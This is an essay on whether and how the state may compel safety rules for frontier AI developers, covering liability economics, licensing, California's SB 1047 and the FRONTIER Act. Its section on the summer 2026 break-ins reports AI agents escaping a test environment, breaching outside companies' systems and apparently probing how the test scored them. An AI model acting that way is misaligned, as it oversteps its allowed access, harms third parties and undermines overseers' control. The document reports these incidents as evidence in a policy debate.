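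Training a frontier model looks more like the dangerous process, since only a handful of companies do it. On that description, the state could forbid the training without compensating the developer, provided the risk was high enough. A developer would probably say instead that it writes and sells software, as thousands of companies do, and that the state owes it compensation for singling it out. Nozick saw that his principle depends heavily on how we classify actions. He also left unresolved what to do about people who risk causing harm they could never pay for. Forbidding all such risks would leave people much less free, but allowing them means that some victims must bear the loss themselves.

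Two strict libertarians could accept every right in Nozick's theory and still disagree about mandatory safety rules if one puts the risk to third parties at 3% and the other puts it at one in a million.

### The case for waiting

Opponents can reasonably say that nobody knows the probabilities. Car insurers have records of millions of accidents, while forecasts of an AI catastrophe rest mostly on judgement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested in 2025 that there was a 25% chance that AI development would lead to disastrous outcomes, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. *Нам не нужны новые законы* (2026), a Russian news report, says that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed warnings about humanity's future, saying "we will not die in 2030". When informed people disagree this much, a legislature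 that acts on the higher estimates might be coercing companies to prevent something that was never going to happen.

Delay can also kill people. If a new model would lead to a medicine that saves 10,000 lives a year, a safety rule that holds the model back for six months would result in about 5,000 deaths. Those people didn't agree to the delay any more than the victims of a pandemic agreed to the risk, and politicians find them easier to ignore because nobody can identify them. This is a good argument against stopping a model without strong evidence. It is much weaker against a rule that makes a company publish a document while its model goes on sale as planned.

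The last argument against compulsion is that the law already deals with dangerous products. Breaking into computers is a crime, and a company whose negligence or defective product injures someone can be made to pay damages. Courts judge harm that has already happened, instead of having to guess at future harm as legislatures do. Liability also covers dangers that no legislator foresaw, and it lets developers, who know their own models best, choose the precautions.

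Huang defended a version of this position at Salesforce's Dreamforce conference on 15 September 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *"We don’t need any new laws," Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*, contrasts his speech with Amodei's appearance on the same stage earlier that day. Infobae's *No necesitamos nuevas leyes ni nuevas regulaciones* (2026) reports that Huang called safety an engineering problem, not a legal one, and said that a company that doubts the safety of its product should not release it. He argued that speed and safety don't conflict, because market forces already push companies to wait until they have something customers will value. He later told CNBC that there were already plenty of laws.

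However, market forces work through customers, and bystanders aren't customers. A company that sells a useful but dangerous model may keep its buyers happy until the model injures someone else. Infobae cites a faulty product from the security company CrowdStrike that disrupted thousands of flights in 2024. The passengers hadn't chosen CrowdStrike and couldn't have taken their business elsewhere. Infobae also notes that Nvidia's growth depends on selling more AI systems. This is a reason to check Huang's argument carefully, but it doesn't refute it.

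Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a different case in an interview with *Politico* published around the start of October, saying that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". In longer quotations in The Daily Beast's *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation*, he says he would not trade those benefits for a promise of no major hacks and no scams, because people will do far more good than bad with AI. Digital Trends' *OpenAI CEO says AI will cause some bad things* reports that he favoured lighter regulation mainly where rules would restrict people's use of AI tools, and that OpenAI supported tougher rules in some areas.

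Altman's argument is closer to Mill's than Huang's is, because it defends the freedom of users. But Altman also told *Politico* that he would not accept "really catastrophic risk", such as a serious loss of control over AI. The laws in California, New York and Illinois concern catastrophic risk almost exclusively, so his argument gives little reason to oppose them. It is a stronger objection to Europe's broader definition of systemic risk, or to a rule that tried to prevent every scam. People may also ask who gets to accept these harms for the victims, since the person who gains from a model is often not the one it harms.

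### What liability would lead a developer to do

Whether the threat of a lawsuit is enough depends on how much a developer stands to lose. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing 500 billion dollars of damage, which is an expected loss of 5 billion. If a precaution that costs 2 billion would remove the risk, society would gain 3 billion on average if the developer took it.

Now suppose the developer is worth 50 billion. A catastrophe would bankrupt the company, but its owners can't lose more than that 50 billion, so the company's expected loss is 1% of 50 billion, or 0.5 billion. It won't spend 2 billion to avoid an expected loss of 0.5 billion, even if its managers know the risk exactly and the courts work perfectly. Raising the damages to a trillion would change nothing, because the company couldn't pay the first 500 billion. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

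The result changes with the developer's wealth and with the share of the damage that victims manage to recover:

| What the company could pay | Share of the damage victims can recover in court | Company's own expected loss | Would it pay 2 billion for the precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 billion | All | 0.5 billion | No |
| 200 billion | All | 2 billion | Indifferent |
| 500 billion or more | All | 5 billion | Yes |
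| 500 billion or more | One third | About 1.7 billion | No |

Opponents of new rules can point to the third row, because the leading developers are now extremely valuable. Some investors hoped for a valuation of $2 trillion when Anthropic offered its shares to the public, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors*. A company worth that much could in theory pay for the whole catastrophe. But most of that valuation reflects expected future profits, which would shrink quickly after an accident on this scale, so victims would probably collect far less. Many would also struggle to prove which model had helped an attacker. Liability is therefore likely to work well for moderate harms by rich companies but badly for the mass-casualty events that the American statutes describe.

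The example also depends on the assumed 1% probability. If the true probability is below 0.4%, the expected damage is less than the precaution's 2 billion cost, and the precaution wastes money. If the precaution also delays a product and the delay costs the public 4 billion, the total cost is 6 billion, and even a 1% risk doesn't justify it. So even where liability leaves a developer with too little reason to be careful, a legislature still has to show that a particular rule is worth its cost.

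A defender of liability has a good answer to the bankruptcy problem, which is to make developers buy insurance. If the company in the example had to insure against the full 500 billion, and the 1% is a yearly risk, a fair premium would be about 5 billion a year before the insurer's own costs. An insurer that could check that the company had taken the precaution would charge it almost nothing. The company would then spend 2 billion on the precaution to save about 5 billion in premiums, without an official telling it which precaution to take.

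But the company wouldn't buy this insurance voluntarily, because it would be paying 5 billion to protect itself from an expected loss of 0.5 billion, and most of the benefit would go to strangers. The state would have to require it. This mandate would give developers more choice than detailed rules do, but an insurer would still want to inspect the company's models, much as an auditor does.

An insurance requirement might even be the harshest mandate of all, because the cover may not exist. The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes the company's warning to investors that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) put OpenAI's cover for emerging AI risks at no more than $300 million, though that figure was disputed.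 In the example, the company would need cover of more than 150 billion, on top of its own 50 billion, before it had a financial reason to take the precaution. That is more than 500 times OpenAI's reported maximum. A law that required so much insurance would in effect stop developers from operating.

### The break-ins of summer 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a "warning shot" for the world. OpenAI concluded that agents without adequate controls can now take dangerous actions that no human directed. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated and found in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying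 to understand how the test would score them.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). In a later lawsuit, several nonprofits also described agents that attacked government websites (Hindustan Times, *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*).

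Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, said in August that the companies had fought meaningful regulation while their systems "breached security barriers and attacked other companies". Huang considered the laboratories' fears a distraction, but Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying that if they can't contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down". That is hard to reconcile with his view that no new laws are needed. If a laboratory refused to close, a government or a court would have to close it, which would be far more coercive than an annual audit.

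The break-ins are strong evidence against the claim that frontier developers wrong no one else. Hugging Face hadn't agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, and entering its systems without permission violates its rights on almost any libertarian theory, however unlikely the break-in was beforehand. The break-ins are much weaker evidence of catastrophic risk. None of these reports describes a death or injury, and a company that fails to contain an agent during a test may still be very unlikely to cause a pandemic.

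The break-ins also do not show that the existing safety rules would have helped. They happened during testing, so a law that only required more tests could have created more opportunities for them. California might not have required the Hugging Face break-in to be reported as a loss of control, since it apparently injured nobody. Ordinary laws against unauthorised access applied more directly.

Mill thought getting drunk was normally nobody else's business, but that a person convicted of violence while drunk could be put under a special restriction and punished for getting drunk again. By analogy, the state has a better reason to restrict a developer whose agents have already entered other companies' systems than one with a clean record. But Mill required a conviction first, which a company's own report of an accident does not provide.

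### Existing law and the courts

Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham University, also believes that existing law covers frontier AI, but she reaches almost the opposite conclusion to Huang's. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), she writes that AI companies have been announcing plans to build "illegally dangerous products". She thinks they ask for a special regulator, and for exemptions from competition law and state law, partly because new arrangements are easier for them to control. She wants stronger rights to sue, more enforcement by state attorneys general, and additional safety laws that supplement these measures. The Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* reports that Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, likewise argued that product liability and tort law already apply to the companies.

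Teachout thinks liability works largely through investors. A company that wants to sell shares must disclose serious risks, or the Securities and Exchange Commission can stop the sale. She argues that once a company admits its product could destroy civilisation, investors won't fund the product and the company won't build it.

Anthropic's share offering was nearly a direct test of this prediction. The prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* adds that the company told investors it could be sued over harm caused by its models. The business was still expected to be worth more than $1 trillion. A hoped-for valuation isn't money invested, and Teachout could reply that investors are calm because legislators have weakened liability, which is one of her complaints. But a simpler explanation, suggested by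 the bankruptcy example, may be that shareholders can lose only what they invested, even if a catastrophe does a hundred times that much damage.

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in a San Francisco court, trying to use existing law to stop frontier development. Public Citizen, the Alliance for Secure AI, the Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund argued under California's law against unfair business practices that the companies were creating a public nuisance and violating state policies on AI safety and computer security. Athrappully reports that the nonprofits asked for an immediate order forbidding the companies to develop or deploy any system more capable than their best current one.

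Other plaintiffs had already asked for something similar. In a 2023 lawsuit, described in Courthouse News' *OpenAI sued over data collection practices*, the plaintiffs sought a temporary freeze on OpenAI's products until, among other things, an independent council could approve their uses. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026 and in September asked the judge to bar it from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight more states sued in October. According to Hindustan Times, they sought financial penalties and an order against self-improving AI unless OpenAI could ensure it was aligned with human values.

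These requests show that relying on existing law needn't leave companies unrestricted until they have to pay damages. A court can order a company to stop, and a company that disobeys faces punishment. The order that the nonprofits want would restrict developers far more than SB 53 does. Their requests aren't evidence of what judges will grant, however, because anyone can ask a court for a drastic remedy. An old precedent is the 1884 court decision that effectively ended hydraulic mining in California, but the Los Angeles Times points out that by then the mines had already devastated the Sacramento Valley.

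An opponent of safety statutes can still prefer the courts, because plaintiffs have to prove their case, while a legislature can pass a law without proving anything. The company can challenge the plaintiffs' evidence, and a judge who finds the danger imaginary will dismiss the suit. But a developer can read the threshold and the reporting deadline in SB 53 before it trains a model, whereas it can't easily predict what a judge will consider unfair or a nuisance. OpenAI seems to have felt this difficulty when its spokesman, responding to Florida, said the company wanted policies that "apply to the entire AI industry – not just one company".

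## Permission before release: licensing, approval and California's SB 1047

An ordinary prohibition lets a company release a model unless the state can show that the release breaks the law, while a licensing rule makes the company wait for an authority's approval. An authority that doesn't answer, because it lacks staff or can't decide, blocks the release just as a refusal would. Opponents of prior approval object that licensing punishes a developer for acting without permission even if its model is perfectly safe.

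### Who has to prove what

Suppose a new model would bring $10 billion in benefits but could cause a disaster costing $500 billion. Releasing it is worthwhile on average if the chance of disaster is below 2%. After extensive testing, experts can say only that the chance is either 0.5% or 5%. Neither the developer nor the state can then prove its case, so the model stays unreleased if the developer has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risk, and is released if the state has to prove that they don't.

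Neither arrangement is always better. If the chance is 0.5%, a refusal gives up 10 billion of benefits to avoid an expected loss of 2.5 billion. If it is 5%, a release risks an expected loss of 25 billion for the same benefits. Someone unsure which figure is right should allow the release only if they give the 5% figure less than a one-in-three chance, so they should refuse if they think the two equally likely. An opponent who accepts this kind of calculation needs a view about the risk, and can't rely only on the unfairness of making developers prove their innocence.

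But there are good reasons to doubt that a licensing office would do this calculation impartially. The public will blame an official for approving a disastrous model, but rarely for blocking a useful one. Delay can also be harmful even if the office approves every model. If a company replaces its best model every six months, a four-month review uses up two-thirds of that time. And an official who can withhold permission can ask for concessions that have nothing to do with safety, which is close to what Hayek feared about commands.

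Supporters of approval can point out that governments already require it for medicines and airliners, because a fine after a disaster doesn't undo the harm. This reply is most convincing when a release is irreversible. A company can take a chatbot off its own servers, but it can't recover model weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

### The licensing proposals of 2023

Altman gave licensing its best-known endorsement on 16 May 2023, when he told a US Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to grant and revoke licences for AI work above a certain level of capability. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework under which an independent body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models. To get a licence, a company would have to maintain programmes for managing risk, testing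 models before release and reporting incidents.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made the most detailed academic case. It gave three reasons why frontier models are hard to regulate after release: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers can't reliably prevent misuse of a model already in use, and the abilities can spread quickly to other people. It concluded that self-regulation probably wouldn't be enough. The options it considered included licensing the release of frontier models, and perhaps their development, and creating a supervisory authority that could identify and punish violations without approving each model.

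Anderljung and colleagues were more cautious than their critics sometimes suggest. They warned about overregulation and admitted that their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise to put in a law. They wanted the definition to cover models that *could* have dangerous abilities, since many precautions have to begin before anyone knows whether a model has such abilities. This is sensible if the aim is to catch unexpected dangers, but opponents dislike this part most, because the state would restrict a company based on what its product might turn out to do.

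A later bill in the U.S. Congress would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, certain chips and rented computing power. None of these federal proposals became law.

### "Permissionless innovation"

The policy analyst Adam Thierer had been arguing against this approach since well before ChatGPT. In his book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), he wrote that experiments with new technologies and business models "should generally be permitted by default" unless somebody made a compelling case that an invention would cause serious harm. Society could deal with any problems later. He contrasted this with a precautionary approach, which restricts an invention until its developers can show that it will not harm anyone.

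Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, applied similar ideas to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He argued that both startups and large companies should be free to build AI as fast as they can, but that large companies should not be allowed to use the government against their competitors. He warned of a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors". His firm invests in AI startups, so it would gain from the policy he recommended, much as the established companies might gain from licences.

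Thierer's exception for serious harm makes his position less absolute than the word "permissionless" suggests. Someone who believes a particular model could help start a pandemic can accept his default and still favour stopping that model. The remaining disagreement is about who has to make the compelling case and how much evidence is enough. Thierer puts that burden on those who want the restriction. But the company that built a frontier model holds most of the evidence about it, so the state may be unable to make its case without first compelling the company to test the model or share its results. Permission by default therefore fits better with reporting and testing duties than with no duties.

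### What SB 1047 required

California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, became the main test of these arguments. Its critics often described it as a licensing scheme. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists three amended versions from June and July and two more from August, so a description that fits one version can be wrong about another.

The version of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that the California Legislature sent to Newsom covered a model trained from scratch only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million in computing power. It also covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on additional data) if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the operation thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would change only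 with inflation.

The "critical harms" SB 1047 addressed were similar to the harms in SB 53, but with a damage threshold of $500 million instead of $1 billion. They also included "other grave harms" of comparable severity, which made the list less predictable.

SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a covered model, to protect it against theft and misuse and be able to shut it down fully. The developer would also have needed a written safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for critical harms and when it would order a shutdown. The protocol would have had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it. The developer would have had to publish a redacted copy and show the attorney general the full version on request.

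Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The bill also prohibited release if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. This went much further than SB 53, which has no such general ban.

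SB 1047 would have required developers to have an independent auditor check their compliance every year from 2026, to have a senior officer sign a yearly statement for the attorney general, and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to shut down the machines those customers were using.

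SB 1047's maximum penalties rose with the cost of the computing power used to train a model. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek up to 10% of that cost for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. For the cheapest covered model, the maximums were at least $10 million and $30 million. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, they were $100 million and $300 million, compared with SB 53's cap of $1 million per violation. The attorney general could also ask for damages or a court order.

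### Critics' descriptions and the text

In its June 2024 analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the bill had caused much "consternation, and misconception". The committee denied that SB 1047 would create a licensing regime, ban AI above a certain size, or impose exorbitant costs on startups. It also said that the models open-source developers download would not contain a permanent kill switch.

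The committee's denial about licensing was only partly convincing. Under the version it was analysing, from 2028 a developer could not lawfully have released a model without a certificate of compliance from a private auditor accredited by a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. The state would not have approved each model itself, but a slow auditor could have delayed a release much as a slow official could.

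The final bill dropped both the certificate and the Division. A developer could release its model without seeking approval, and had up to 30 days after release to send the attorney general its first statement of compliance. The bill also created a Board of Frontier Models, whose main job was to approve regulations, such as changes to the computing threshold.

Critics also warned that developers could go to prison. Earlier versions of the bill required a company to certify its compliance under penalty of perjury, so an executive who knowingly lied to the state could have committed a crime, though an honest mistake about a model's safety would not have been perjury. The August amendments removed the perjury provision, and the final bill provided only civil remedies for breaking its safety duties.

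| Criticism | Earlier versions | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
| A developer needs permission to release a model | From 2028, it needs a certificate from an accredited private auditor | It needs no certificate and can send its compliance statement after release |
| Developers could go to prison | Knowingly false certification could be perjury | Only civil remedies for breaches of the safety duties |
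| Developers must be able to shut down copies they don't control | The June definition of a shutdown includes "a covered model", without saying who controls it | The duty covers only models and copies that the developer controls |
| A court could order a company to delete its model | The June version lists deletion as a remedy after harm or an imminent threat | The bill doesn't mention deletion, but lets a court grant any relief it considers appropriate |
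| The bill bans open models | No ban, but the developer must give "reasonable assurance" about modified copies | No ban, but the developer must take "reasonable care" over modified copies |

The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" made the bill resemble existing law more closely. The Senate Judiciary Committee noted in its analysis that Californians are already responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. Under the final text, a court would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of other companies with similarly powerful models.

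The amendments may have made the bill stricter in one respect. According to the June summary, the main remedies, including court orders, were available only in response to harm or an imminent threat. The final text kept that limit for the large civil penalties but didn't repeat it in the separate clause on court orders. The attorney general could therefore have argued for a court order stopping a release before anything went wrong, though a judge would have had to agree.

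The claim that SB 1047 was a licensing law is therefore wrong about the final bill, though it is nearly right about the June version. A better criticism of the final bill is that "unreasonable risk" is vague. A company might hold back a useful model because it can't predict how a court would judge it, even though no official ordered the delay. Negligence law already creates this kind of uncertainty, but SB 1047 would have added penalties tied to the cost of training.

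### Developers of open-weight models

Open-weight developers publish their models' weights so that anyone can run and modify the models on their own computers. Some fears about how SB 1047 would affect these developers were unfounded. The final bill didn't require them to switch off copies that others had downloaded, and a programmer who adapted an open model cheaply would not have become responsible for it. Someone who fine-tuned a model would have counted as the developer of a new covered model only if they spent more than $10 million and used a very large amount of computing power on the fine-tuning.

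However, the original developer still had duties after somebody downloaded the weights. The bill required it to take reasonable care to prevent "covered model derivatives", which include unmodified copies and copies combined with other software, from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer also had to explain how its tests dealt with later modifications. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) described liability as applying to models that developers "directly control". That is accurate for the shutdown duty but too narrow for the duty of care.

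A closed developer can keep improving its safeguards after release, whereas a user who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards. If only safeguards stop a model from giving serious help with a biological weapon, a company selling access through its own servers might be able to show that it took reasonable care, but a company publishing the weights would find this much harder. SB 1047 could therefore have prevented some open releases without mentioning open models.

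SB 1047 left some doubt about which fine-tuned models counted as derivatives. One part of the definition covered copies fine-tuned below the computing threshold, but it appeared to require that the fine-tuning cost *more* than $10 million. Read literally, this left out cheap fine-tuning, a common way to remove safeguards. It was probably a mistake, and a court might have avoided the problem by relying on the separate duty to test for later modifications.

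Supporters can accept that the bill was harder on open developers and still think this was fair, because mistakes with open models are harder to correct. But open models have benefits that closed ones don't. Researchers can inspect them, and small companies can use them without depending on a supplier that may raise its prices. A safety rule that ignored those benefits would stop too many releases. The bill's phrase "unreasonable risk" allows a court to consider them, although the bill doesn't say that it must.

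### The letters, the votes and the veto

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in an August 2024 letter, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier AI and that the bill would slow progress in California. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote that the bill would harm academic research and open-source development. Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against it. The California Chamber of Commerce and the technology trade groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress had declared their opposition by the time of the Assembly committee's analysis.

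On the other side, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote in support of the bill, which they considered a bare minimum. Its formal sponsors included the advocacy groups Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode Justice. After the August amendments, Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024) quotes it as saying some provisions were still "concerning or ambiguous to us".

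Wiener's main defence was that the bill required little that companies had not already promised. ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures* says he called it a "commonsense measure" that turned the large companies' commitments into law. This is a good reply to the complaint that compliance would be ruinous, but a weaker one to the coercion objection, because the state may not be entitled to enforce every promise with a fine, and the bill's ban on unreasonable risk was broader than a duty to keep promises.

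The California Senate first passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1. In late August the Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the page *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September, but his reasons offer little support to opponents of compulsion. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might be equally dangerous, and said it could give the public "a false sense of security". He also thought the bill should have considered whether a system made critical decisions or was used in a high-risk setting, instead of applying strict standards to a large model's most basic functions.

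The first complaint supports regulating more companies, and the second supports regulating some uses less. Neither implies that companies have a right to release models without state interference. Newsom agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, and wrote that there must be "severe consequences for bad actors". He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing, and he asked Li and other academics to study the risks. He didn't say in the message how much evidence would be enough, so he left the question about the burden of proof unanswered.

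Wiener responded that the companies now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", Legal Dive reported. In *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi thought the veto message exaggerated the bill's demands, and described the bill as mostly requiring a developer to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. That description fits SB 53 better. It understates SB 1047's ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk, which would have applied even to a company that followed its own policy.

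### Regulatory capture

Many opponents add a separate premise to the coercion objection, which is that large companies want safety rules to restrain their rivals. The economist George Stigler gave the classic version of this argument in 1971, when he claimed that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. If his claim holds for frontier AI, the state is lending its power to some developers to use against others rather than protecting strangers from developers.

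The evidence from 2023 is suggestive. Altman asked for licences when OpenAI had the most famous product on the market. *Frontier AI Regulation* had co-authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, although it says that authorship doesn't imply agreement with every claim or endorsement by an employer. Licensing can also protect an incumbent that never asked for it, because the incumbent already has lawyers and safety staff, while a new competitor must hire them.

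The fight over SB 1047 is evidence against regulatory capture. OpenAI opposed the bill, which it would have had little reason to do if the bill favored the leading companies. A believer in capture could reply that OpenAI was waiting for a federal law it could influence more easily, but then almost any position the company took would fit the theory. Anthropic provides better evidence of influence, because it asked for amendments and got several of them. Those changes may have served Anthropic's interests, but they mostly reduced the state's power over every covered developer, so they didn't obviously hurt its competitors.

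Supporters usually answer the capture argument by saying that small companies are exempt. West Hawaii Today reports that Wiener relied on the $100 million and $10 million thresholds to show that the bill would spare most startups. A startup that builds an app on another company's model would have had no duties as a developer. But the thresholds wouldn't have protected a company trying to become a frontier developer, which is the kind of competitor incumbents should fear most.

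How much the rules hurt that company depends on the cost of compliance relative to its spending. Suppose they cost every covered company $5 million a year. That would be 1.7% of the budget of a company that spends $300 million a year on AI development, and 0.05% for one that spends $10 billion. Even the larger share is unlikely to decide who can build a frontier model, because computing power costs so much more. A licence that took a year to obtain could keep a company out, because its investors may not wait. The capture argument is therefore considerably stronger against prior approval than against disclosure.

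Capture can also make rules too weak. A regulator that depends on the companies for expertise may accept inadequate tests, and an auditor who wants next year's contract may be lenient with a client. SB 1047 tried to limit capture by barring members of its Board from having a financial interest in a company the Board regulated, though it reserved one of the nine seats for someone from the AI industry. The fact that a company lobbied for a rule doesn't settle whether the rule is justified. An airline may support safety inspections because they hurt a careless competitor, but the inspections may still save lives.

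### Who could stop a release under the 2026 proposals

By 2026, American proposals differed mainly in who would make the decision. Amodei favoured a federal agency. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested a standards body funded by the industry, while Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, proposed government review. On its own, an industry-funded body is the least coercive of these, since it can't fine a company that ignores it. But if a statute makes its approval a condition of release, it becomes a licensing authority, with an obvious risk of capture by the industry that funds it.

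The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework that addresses what happens when a regulator doesn't respond. A developer would have to submit its model before release to CAISI, a centre for AI standards in the Commerce Department. CAISI couldn't block the model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead with the release. The report points out that the requirement is therefore only as strong as CAISI's capacity to finish its evaluations on time. A government could weaken the rule by hiring fewer evaluators.

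The FRONTIER Act also lets developers release models without approval. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that they took it from their broader Great American AI Act. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the earlier draft set its main threshold at $500 million in annual revenue.

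The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets several tiers of developer. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A "large" frontier developer also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. Using spending as well as revenue brings in companies that have raised billions from investors but sell very little. The bill would let the government raise these thresholds by regulation but not lower them, so lobbying by companies near a threshold could only reduce the number covered.

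Large developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements, and hire an auditor every year. Very large developers would also have to hire a federally licensed private assessor, called an independent verification organisation. At least every six months, the assessor would judge whether the company's precautions were good enough that the expected benefits of its models outweighed their catastrophic risks. This is the same comparison as in the example with a 2% threshold, and the probabilities would be just as uncertain.

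The assessor can recommend changes, but only the Secretary of Commerce can suspend a model. If the assessor finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary within 72 hours. Licensed assessors would be immune from most lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, unless wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Immunity could help attract assessors to a risky new business, but it also removes one reason for them to be careful. They could still lose their licences for bad work.

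The Secretary's emergency powers are the most coercive part of the bill. The Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could issue a provisional order before the full written finding and, in urgent cases, without warning the company. The order would lapse after at most 45 days. The company could ask for a hearing within 10 days, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to decide. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, but an official chosen by the Secretary could conduct the hearing.

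No court could review the evidence for a provisional order while only that order was in force, although a company could still challenge the law itself as unconstitutional. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after making a new finding. A federal court in Washington could set aside a final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful, but going to court wouldn't automatically suspend it. Breaking the order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years. The FRONTIER Act contains the kind of criminal penalty that SB 1047's critics feared, although it applies to defying an order rather than misjudging a model.

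The word "imminent" may limit the Secretary less than it appears to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material *risk* of mass harm. An official could therefore argue that a model presents such a risk today even if the harm is years away. A court might read "imminent" more strictly, but the company could lose up to 45 days before a court considered the question. Opponents would have a good case for a narrower definition.

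The bill also protects developers in a way that a licensing law would not. Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through these orders. The Secretary would have to give reasons, state what the company must do to end the restriction, and report to Congress. The developer would never have to prove that its model is safe before releasing it.

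| Design | What happens if no official acts | Who can stop a release | Who must make the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing, as proposed in 2023 | The model stays unreleased | The licensing authority | The developer, to the authority |
| SB 1047, June 2024 version, from 2028 | The model stays unreleased unless an accredited auditor certifies compliance | The auditor, or a court after harm or an imminent threat | The developer, to the auditor |
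| SB 1047, final version | The developer may release | A court | The attorney general, to a judge |
| CAISI evaluation with a deadline | The developer may release after the deadline | CAISI cannot | Nobody has to win approval |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer may release | The Secretary of Commerce | The Secretary, at a hearing; then the developer, if it challenges a final order in court |

Open-weight developers would have particular reason to worry about the emergency power. An order would bind the developer, its affiliates and people who knowingly act together with them. It would cover modified versions of the model, but it probably wouldn't bind a stranger who had already downloaded the weights and was working alone. To achieve much, a Secretary with doubts about an open model would therefore have to act before its release, when there is the least evidence about how people will use it.

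Trade groups have raised more ordinary objections. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade group, said the earlier draft's "aggressive auditing regime" could endanger trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The FRONTIER Act would let companies impose security rules on assessors and remove trade secrets from published reports. The Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far but doubted that Congress would pass it without weakening it.

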